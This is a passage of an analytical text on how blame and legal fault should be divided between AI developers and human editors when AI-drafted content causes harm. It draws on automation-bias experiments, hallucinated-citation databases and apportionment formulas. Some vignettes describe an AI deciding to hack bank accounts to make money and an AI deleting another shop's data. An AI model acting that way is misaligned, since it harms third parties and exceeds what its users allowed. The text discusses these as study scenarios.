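Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the people who operate automated systems sometimes protect the system instead, by absorbing blame that belongs to it and the people behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error.

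Elish sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Its software failed to recognize her, and the Volvo's own safety features were off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver may well have deserved some blame, because investigators questioned whether she had been watching her phone. But Elish argues that Uber had given her a job that people do badly, which was to watch a machine for hours and take over in an instant.

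Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display wrongly showed that the dose had not been delivered, so technicians gave it again. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced them to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish thinks operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

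The leaflet's publisher had far more control than any of these operators. It could change every word, it faced no alarms, and it could easily find a reliable source for the dose, so blaming it is mostly fair. But suppose the publisher pays a freelancer to approve 80 leaflets a day, which leaves no time to look up doses. If the publisher and the developer then both point to her signature, they are using her as a crumple zone. Most of the blame placed on her belongs to the publisher, which set the pace, and some may belong to the developer if it sold the model on the promise that one person could approve that many.

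### Less credit but the same blame

Even an editor who has real control may get more blame than credit. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) starts from the different standards people apply to good and bad results. Carelessness is enough to earn blame, but credit usually takes effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who lets a model do the writing therefore loses credit when the result is good and keeps the blame when it is bad. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026) describes this as "losing on both sides".

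If the publisher's next leaflet were excellent, the publisher would deserve little credit for text it had only polished. That seems fair, because a publisher that wants credit can earn it by finding the errors. The developer may try to advertise its model's good drafts and disclaim the bad ones. If it takes credit for the quality of its model's writing, it should also accept blame for errors it could have fixed.

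In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge users this way. They analyzed answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard model, or with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post then either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used a standard model instead of no AI.

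| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (not statistically significant) |

A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore, so it is left out. In the other three countries, Robin got less credit but not significantly less blame. In the United Kingdom and the United States, Robin regained most of the lost credit by using the model trained on Robin's own writing, presumably because participants counted the earlier work as Robin's effort. In China, Robin did not get significantly more credit for using that model than for using the standard one.

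The results fit the prediction, but participants could rate only Robin, not the company that made the model. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would blame the user less if the developer had been careless.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) did include a developer. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone fully. When the researchers added a developer who had skipped security tests, ratings of the user fell significantly while ratings of the AI hardly changed. This happened even though the user in the new version also left the AI unsupervised, which makes that user a little more like our publisher.

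A related experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, without adding another person. Average blame for the user fell from 49.7 to 28.2. Participants seem to have passed blame around as if it were limited, although nobody had asked them to. But the total wasn't fixed, since the average scores add up to about 123 in the basic story and 177 in the two-part version.

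The user's own conduct made a large difference. When the user had ordered the AI to hack the accounts, splitting the AI in two did not significantly reduce the user's blame, and adding a developer lowered ratings of the user less. The publisher falls somewhere between a user who ordered the hacking and one who did not, since it meant no harm but neglected an obvious duty. A developer's lawyer and a publisher's lawyer can therefore each expect to gain something by describing the other company's failures in detail. The experiments show how people tend to react, and the pie fallacy may be the reason.

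People can also blame the AI itself. In three studies, Joo (2024, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*) found that people were more likely to blame an AI if they saw it as having a humanlike mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found with mock jurors that when courts leave the AI out, some of its blame can move to the user or the victim.

### The same careless edit with no injury

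In the leaflet example, one job in 1,000 injures a patient when neither company takes care. So if 1,000 publishers make the same careless edits to drafts from the same untested model, about 999 will injure nobody. The publisher whose leaflet does injure a patient behaved no worse than the others. Whether it deserves more blame is a question about moral luck, the idea that how we should judge people can depend on events outside their control.

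Bernstein describes the standard example of two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits and kills a pedestrian. Zimmerman accepts that only the unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but denies that this makes her a worse person or more deserving of blame. She just has more to answer for. This seems about right for the leaflet too. Only the unlucky publisher has harmed a patient and owes an apology and compensation. But if the lucky publishers found out what they had printed, they would have just as much reason to be ashamed of how they worked.

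People who tie blame to causal contribution have to accept more luck than this. Bernstein points out that the size of a person's contribution can also depend on things that person doesn't control, which she calls "proportionality luck". If blame followed contribution, the publisher's blame could rise or fall with how well the developer tested its model, even though the publisher had no say in the testing.

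Luck is a much weaker excuse for the developer than for the publisher. A single careless publisher will probably injure no one, but a developer whose untested model handles a million such jobs should expect about 1,000 injuries, even though it cannot know which patients will suffer them.

### Why a court may still need percentages

A court, unlike a moral critic, has to decide who bears a loss. *Theories of Tort Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a basic question of tort law as who should bear the costs of life's misfortunes. The patient's loss is $1,000,000, and all of it has to fall on someone. Even if both companies are fully to blame, the court can't order each to pay $1,000,000 and let the patient keep $2,000,000 as compensation. If one company pays the whole sum, the court needs a way to decide how much the other should repay it.

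Zimmerman's view of blame therefore fits quite well with joint and several liability, which uses percentages only to decide what the companies owe each other. His view doesn't prove that rule correct, because people can deserve full blame without owing full compensation. But percentages aren't automatically fairer either, and Barker cautions that rules for sharing losses are often presented as morally superior when this is true only in some cases.

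A jury can assign percentages without believing that blame has a fixed total. Suppose it rates the blameworthiness of the developer's conduct at 60 out of 100 and the publisher's at 90. Dividing each rating by their sum gives shares of 40% and 60%, or $400,000 and $600,000 of a $1 million award. If new evidence then shows that the developer had done some testing, and the developer's rating falls to 30, the shares become 25% and 75%. The publisher now owes $750,000, although its conduct is still rated 90. This is a reasonable way to divide a debt between two companies, but the publisher's larger share does not mean that it is more blameworthy than before.

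## Whether editors can catch the AI's errors

How much fault a jury assigns to the leaflet's publisher should depend partly on how easily the publisher could have caught the wrong dose. Treating the edit as a superseding cause, or protecting the developer once a professional takes over, makes most sense if editors usually find the errors in AI drafts. The learned-intermediary rule rests on the same assumption about doctors. Strict liability makes most sense if editors often miss the errors, because then only the developer can prevent many of the injuries.

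Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. An editor can show this bias by not checking at all, as the leaflet's publisher did, or by considering the AI's answer and wrongly accepting it. Most experiments test the second mistake.

### Experiments with doctors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, and scored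 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored only about 62% on the other three.

Both groups were offered AI recommendations, so the trial can't show whether a doctor with a faulty model does worse than a doctor with no model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' answers with and without AI. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

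An editor usually has a harder job than these doctors, who had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who edits an AI draft nearly always sees the AI's version first, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, had more alarming results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

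Pathologists did much better in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the trial counted only 12 in which adopting the AI's error clearly did harm. This suggests that experts with a good model can avoid most of the damage, but not that the pathologists caught 90% of the errors, since they might have misread some of the other 108 samples even without the AI.

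Checking can also work well on text. The review *For the record*, which covers voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare such a note with what they remember, whereas the leaflet's publisher had to open the official product information to check the dose.

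Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result than the AI would produce by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two randomized trials in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

These results matter for fault as well as safety. If most careful professionals would have missed an error, an editor's failure to catch it is weak evidence of carelessness, and the developer should have expected editors to miss it. The publisher can't make that argument about the dose, which it never tried to check.

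### Programming, law and news

In the best-known experiment on programmers, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was far weaker than current models, so the code might well be better today. The misplaced confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of their code have little reason to check it.

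Research on AI in law has mostly tested the tools rather than the people who check their output. The studies surveyed in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) measure how often legal AI makes mistakes, how well it verifies citations, and whether law professors prefer its answers, but not how many AI errors a reviewing lawyer catches. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some American public defenders said that misleading summaries of the law were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. A quick search shows that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

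*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a very small study in which professional journalists edited AI scripts for short videos. The finished scripts contained 14 errors, nine of which came from the AI. Many were faults of style or length rather than fact. One script included the phrase "training my own railings", and the journalist explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The nine errors are only the ones that got through, so they don't show what share of the AI's errors the journalists caught. Counts of errors in published work have the same limitation.

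### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, most often citations of cases that don't exist. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers relied on at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The database listed 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

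These counts can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people drafted with AI. For example, 2,334 failures would be a lot in 20,000 filings and very few in 20 million. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court addressed the problem, so the count also leaves out errors that a lawyer corrected before filing and errors that nobody noticed.

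Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions in these cases involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of the British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list and hadn't checked it, and a syndication company had distributed it. The freelancer, the syndication company or the newspaper could have found the problem by searching for a few titles. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a consulting firm's report that contained many AI hallucinations.

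Two larger audits started from a known number of documents. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran an AI detector on about 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. In a sample, 41% of the articles the detector labeled AI-generated contained invented claims, compared with about 5% of those it labeled human-written. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were invented, only a fraction of which moderators and journals caught.

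The audits are better evidence than a list of scandals, but both examined work that was already public. So the newspaper audit can't show how many false claims editors removed before publication, or whether an editor looked at a given article. It does show that readers can't assume somebody has checked an article.

### What the developer controls

A developer decides how its model presents a draft, including whether each claim links to a source. Links should help by making checking quicker, but Chanda's experiment shows how they can also mislead. The doctors judged for themselves whether the AI's sources supported its answer, and doctors who reached different judgments behaved very differently.

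| Situation | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong and AI was right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right and AI was wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good or bad sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a link next to the leaflet's dose would have let the publisher see the mistake in seconds if it led to the right page of the product information, but might have convinced the publisher that the draft was right if it led to a page about a similar medicine taken daily.

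A developer can also mark the claims it is least sure of. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that highlights statements a witness transcript doesn't fully support and takes the user to the relevant lines. In one example, a summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy, but the transcript gave only the amount, with no mention of life insurance. The idea is promising, though Farzi and colleagues did not test whether lawyers using the prototype catch more errors.

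Marking uncertainty works only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that legal AI systems made many errors with high confidence. A marker that misses those errors could do harm, because an editor might assume an unmarked dose is safe. Explanations don't solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* reports a study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

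General warnings seem to do little. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers keep filing invented citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Experience may teach people more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had come across none. But students who check more also find more invented citations, so the survey can't show that the experience made them more careful.

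Many people suspect that fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The earlier guess that polishing made the leaflet's wrong dose more believable is equally uncertain.

### What the editor controls

The editor controls how much time the check gets. In one simulation described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a single draft note. The freelancer in the earlier example of a moral crumple zone had to approve 80 leaflets a day, which gives her six minutes to read and check each one in an eight-hour day. That is clearly too little time for a check that costs $150. None of the experiments above compared a tight deadline with a loose one, so they can't show how many more errors a rushed editor misses.

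An editor can also choose who does the checking. Experience helped the radiologists, but even the best group got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Given the evidence about order, it may help more if the checker writes down the correct dose from the product information before opening the draft.

Another option is to use one AI to check another. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. The best system found 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. That may be acceptable to a lawyer who would otherwise have to look up every citation, but someone who has dismissed a dozen false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

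### Whether better models make editors less watchful

When a model is rarely wrong, checking its work starts to feel like a waste of time, so editors may miss more of its errors. This could cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model gets the dose wrong in 100 of every 1,000 leaflets and the editor misses one error in five, so 20 leaflets with wrong doses reach patients. A better model gets only 20 wrong, but the editor has come to trust it and misses four errors in five, so 16 still reach patients. An 80% drop in the model's errors has reduced the errors that reach patients by only 20%.

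Nobody has shown that the effect is this large. The radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which may have made them too trusting. But they all saw the same 10, so the experiment can't separate that from other causes. The pathologists' AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings, and they seldom made an error by following it. A convincing test would give similar editors either a weaker or a stronger model for several weeks, then plant the same errors in both models' drafts.

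Robert reports that the number of cases in the court database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. Lee, however, says he was wrong to expect that better technology would have largely solved the problem by now.

The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database listed only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably add more for the recent quarters too. Even a real fall in invented citations wouldn't show that lawyers had stayed alert, because a better model gives them fewer errors to catch. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the remaining errors will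 be the hardest kind to spot.

### How much control the editor had

An editor's control over a flaw it passes on depends on whether it can check the point against something outside the draft. The radiologists had only their own judgment to set against the AI's, while the leaflet's publisher could look up the dose and get a definite answer. The publisher had to decide which of the leaflet's many facts to look up, but the dose is the obvious place to start. So it had a good deal of control over this error, far more than the doctors had in most of the experiments.

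Polishing around a flaw gives the editor full control over the prose, but the error is no easier to see until somebody points it out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who had used AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. After the other side complained, the lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases. By then the lawyer knew where to look and had nearly complete control, whereas nobody had alerted the leaflet's publisher to the error.

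The publisher had almost complete control over removing the safeguard, because the line about the pharmacist was on the screen and the publisher chose to delete it. Anyone who reviewed the leaflet afterwards would have had much less control. *For the record* points out that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize what is absent. AI checkers struggle with them too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

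If the publisher introduces an error by typing "daily" into a correct draft, it has complete control, and automation bias plays no part in the mistake. If the publisher instead asked the model to shorten a correct leaflet and the model changed "weekly" to "daily", the publisher would be passing on an AI error in a sentence it had already checked and had little reason to reread. Even corrections need a fresh check. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers caught citing fake cases had filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

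An editor who deliberately makes a harmless draft harmful has complete control. For example, if an editor inserts a wrong dose to poison someone, the fact that people often miss errors is no excuse, because the editor put the error there on purpose.

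## Whether shares of responsibility can be measured

The publisher could easily have caught the wrong dose, but a jury can't tell from that whether the publisher's share of the fault should be 60%, 70% or 80%. Under several liability, each percentage point in the leaflet case shifts $10,000 of debt from one company to the other. To justify a figure like 70%, a court has to find out what happened and then turn those findings into a number, which is usually harder.

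### The record of who wrote what

An edited draft can leave a good deal of evidence behind.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can prove about the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The publisher and the developer | Whether the publisher asked for a new leaflet or pasted in an old one to shorten |
| Saved AI draft | The publisher, and the developer if it keeps outputs | Whether the model wrote "daily" |
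| Version history | The publisher, or the company that runs its word processor | When someone deleted the pharmacist line, and from which account |
| Model logs | The developer | Which version of the model answered, and under what hidden instructions |
| Provenance marks | Anyone with the file and the right detector | That a model produced some of the text |

The wording of the saved draft probably affects what the developer owes more than any formula for dividing fault. The developer owes its $300,000 share if the draft contains "daily", but nothing if it contains "weekly", because then the publisher typed the error. The publisher may hold the only copy, though, and a publisher that typed the error has a reason to get rid of it. The developer's logs could settle the question, but developers often delete logs on a schedule, and some business customers arrange for the developer to store nothing.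 A court can sometimes tell a jury to assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party, but this does little about routine deletion.

A version history often begins only when someone pastes the draft into a document, so it records 600 words from a model as one large insertion, just as it would 600 words from an old leaflet. The history can show that the publisher opened the file at 3:40 and published it at 3:46, which leaves little time for checking, but it can't show whether anyone looked at the dose.

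An expert who reruns the prompt once and gets "weekly" has proved very little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same prompt can produce the right dose one time and the wrong dose the next. Running it 1,000 times on the same version of the model would give an error rate, and a high rate would suggest that ordinary testing would have exposed the problem. If the developer has withdrawn that version, only the developer may be able to run this test.

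Provenance marks are the weakest evidence here. Some are signed labels attached to a file, and others are watermarks, statistical patterns in word choice. Copying the text into a new file loses the label, and heavy editing weakens the watermark. Even a perfect mark would prove only that a model had helped, which neither company disputes. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) states that disclosure and provenance can reveal that AI was involved, but not who "understands, endorses, and answers for" the resulting judgments. A dated note with an employee's name and the words "dose checked against the product information" would give a court far more information than a watermark.

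### Counting what else would have to change

Computer scientists have tried to calculate responsibility from facts like these. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns the yes-or-no but-for test into a scale. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. A party that did not cause the outcome gets zero.

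Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six is decisive. No other votes have to change, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

In the leaflet case, the wrong draft and the missed check were both decisive, so the developer and the publisher each have a degree of 1, for a total of 2. The degrees total 6 for the six voters in the close election and 11/6 for the 11 voters in the unanimous one. These numbers can't be shares of a debt, which must add up to one. A court could scale them down so that they did, but in the leaflet case that gives an equal split, which reflects only that each failure was necessary.

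The measure is more informative when there is a spare cause. Suppose the publisher had also typed the wrong dose into the leaflet's heading, and the patient would have followed either line. Correcting the model's error alone would no longer have saved the patient, so k is 1 for the developer and its degree falls to 1/2. The publisher's failure to check keeps a degree of 1, since a proper check would have caught both lines. These degrees may describe causation fairly, but they are a poor reason to let the developer pay less, because it tested its model just as badly in both cases.

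Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what people knew. It is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose a firing squad has ten members, only one rifle is loaded, and nobody knows which. The person with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. If each member thinks every rifle is equally likely to be loaded, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

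For the leaflet, this measure depends almost entirely on what knowledge the court attributes to the publisher. When the developer has been careless, a check by the publisher prevents an injury in about four jobs in 10,000, according to the care table. A publisher that knew only this would have a degree of blame of 0.0004. But a publisher that had looked up the dose would have known that this leaflet was dangerous, and its degree of blame for printing it anyway would be close to 1. The patient's lawyer would ask the court to assume the knowledge that the publisher should have had. Chockler and Halpern anticipate this argument in their example of a doctor who failed to check a patient's blood pressure. The court would have to settle the argument before it could apply their formula.

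They also warn that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to each person. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". A rough match is useful for psychology, but a court can't use it to decide whether someone's share is 30% or 40%.

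### Averaging the risk each party added

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide what a group produces together, gives shares that add up to the total. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) applies the method to people who have jointly caused damage.

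The care table has the numbers to try this on the leaflet. The expected injury cost is $100 a job when both companies are careful and $1,000 when both are careless. Their carelessness therefore adds $900 a job to divide between them.

| Order | Added by the developer's carelessness | Added by the publisher's carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer becomes careless first | $500 (from $100 to $600) | $400 (from $600 to $1,000) |
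| Publisher becomes careless first | $600 (from $400 to $1,000) | $300 (from $100 to $400) |
| Average | $550 | $350 |
| Share of the $900 | 61% | 39% |

The result is a causal share, which is how much a party contributed to the harm or its likelihood, regardless of how well the party behaved. With that share, the developer would owe about $611,000, more than twice the $300,000 it would owe with a 30% fault share.

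Much of the gap arises because the calculation counts the risk each company added but leaves out how badly each behaved and what care would have cost. A jury following section 8 of the Restatement would also weigh conduct, such as the deletion of the line about the pharmacist. The publisher could have done its part for $150, less than half of what the developer would have had to spend, and many people would find the publisher's failure harder to excuse for that reason.

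Another reason is that the 61% describes the average injury, not this patient's. On the simplest reading of the care table, 10,000 careless jobs injure ten patients. Only the developer's care would have saved five of them, only the publisher's would have saved three, and either company's would have saved one. The last would have been injured anyway. Assigning the developer its five injuries and half of the shared one gives it 5.5 of the nine preventable injuries, or 61%. But the leaflet patient is the one whom either company could have saved, and for that injury alone the Shapley value gives an equal split.

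Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to damage that has already happened. They argue that it suits a court because the shares always add up to the whole loss, parties who contribute equally pay equally, and nobody's share falls when their contribution rises. Their approach also lets a judge give more weight to the party that behaved worse, rather than treating the parties equally. With weights of 30 and 70, the leaflet's loss divides 30/70.

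The weights make the formula fairer but also much less useful for correcting a jury. Ferey and Dehez would accept any division in which each party pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its involvement added. Neither company would have caused this overdose alone, and each one's involvement added all of the damage, so every division from 0/100 to 100/0 passes. If a jury picks 30/70, the formula can show which weights produce that division, but not whether those weights are right.

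The same test allows a much narrower range when applied to the risk figures. The developer's carelessness adds $500 a job by itself and at most $600, so its share of the $900 would have to fall between 56% and 67%. A 30% share fails the test, so anyone who defends a 30/70 split has to say that fault shares measure something other than added risk. Section 8 supports that answer, but it means the jury is judging conduct, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

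The calculation works better when harm arrives in stages. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a bank employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt. A hospital then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the first sum and 25% of the second, for a total of £81,947. The hospital trust bore the remaining £84,006. The judges could separate the two harms on the evidence, so they needed discretion only to divide the harm from the amputation. Dividing that part equally would have cost the bank another £28,002.

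Edited drafts can cause harm in stages too. Suppose the leaflet patient felt ill after three days and called the publisher, which told the patient to carry on. The harm from the first three days would still be a shared loss, but a court could assign most of the later harm to the publisher. A court could not divide the harm from a single overdose this way.

The shares also depend on which parties are counted. Suppose two careless publishers printed the same wrong dose from the same model, and the patient read both leaflets, either of which would have caused the overdose. The Shapley value gives each publisher one-sixth and the developer two-thirds, up from a half when there was only one publisher. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the developer 1 and each publisher 1/2, or 50%, 25% and 25% when scaled to total 100%. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains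 that their measure considers only the smallest set of changes, while a Shapley calculation takes account of every group a party could belong to. Both are sensible things to count, and on these facts the choice between them changes the developer's share by about $167,000.

### How mock jurors divide fault

Real jurors use none of these formulas. The best evidence on what they might do with an AI case comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose experiment lies behind their proposal to bring back joint and several liability. They gave 199 Americans a short lesson on legal fault and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000:

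- A fan used AI and other software to fake an influencer's voice, and a scammer played one of the recordings to her husband to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast as well.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later revealed long excerpts to strangers.
- An AI system that was fixing a restaurant's website deleted a neighboring shop's data.

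Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and had them divide it again. Finally, participants learned some of the rules for calculating damages from fault and divided it a third time, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI at least once. Participants blamed it in nearly 40% of answers about the novel and the deleted data, where the company's product had helped cause the harm, and much less often in the other two cases. How humanlike they considered the AI systems they used every day made little difference, whereas Joo found a stronger link in the earlier studies of AI as a scapegoat.

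What happened to the AI's share of the blame depends on how one counts it. Three participants initially divided the blame in the novel case the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, they divided it in three different ways.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of it to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
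| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifted more fault to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should absorb all of the AI's blame, then 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) misplaced some of it on the victim or the user. But this count includes people who only scaled up the other shares in proportion, as in the middle row. Compared with proportional scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27%) gave extra blame to the victim or the user. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changed how people saw the others. Even that figure may be too high, because some participants may simply have changed their minds, and no comparison group answered a second time with the AI still on the list.

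The experiment's most useful result for the leaflet is how consistently participants divided fault. Participants answered whether each party had helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues ranked the parties by those answers. In 84% of the pairs they compared, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one, compared with 58% if each participant's percentages were shuffled at random. When a participant had given identical answers about two parties, however, the two parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for random shuffling.

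People seem fairly good at deciding who was more at fault but poor at deciding by how much. The 37% may overstate the problem, because yes-or-no questions miss real differences. The answers would be identical for the leaflet's developer and its publisher, since each helped cause the overdose and could and should have prevented it, but a juror could still have good reasons to place them 40 points apart.

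Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people bend their percentages to reach a result they like. Some participants learned about a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a company liable for everything once it has 51% of the fault. Only ten of their 258 answers (3.9%) then crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 (2.3%) from participants who learned only about rules without a threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, though together they moved results slightly in the victim's favor.

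A few of the crossings are hard to take at face value. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming it had promised to keep users' data safe, though the case mentioned no such promise. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the claim, and described this as "a small adjustment". Ten crossings are too few to show how real jurors would behave, especially as many answers began far from a threshold. Participants also didn't know which parties could pay, whereas a real juror might guess that a software company has more money than a small publisher.

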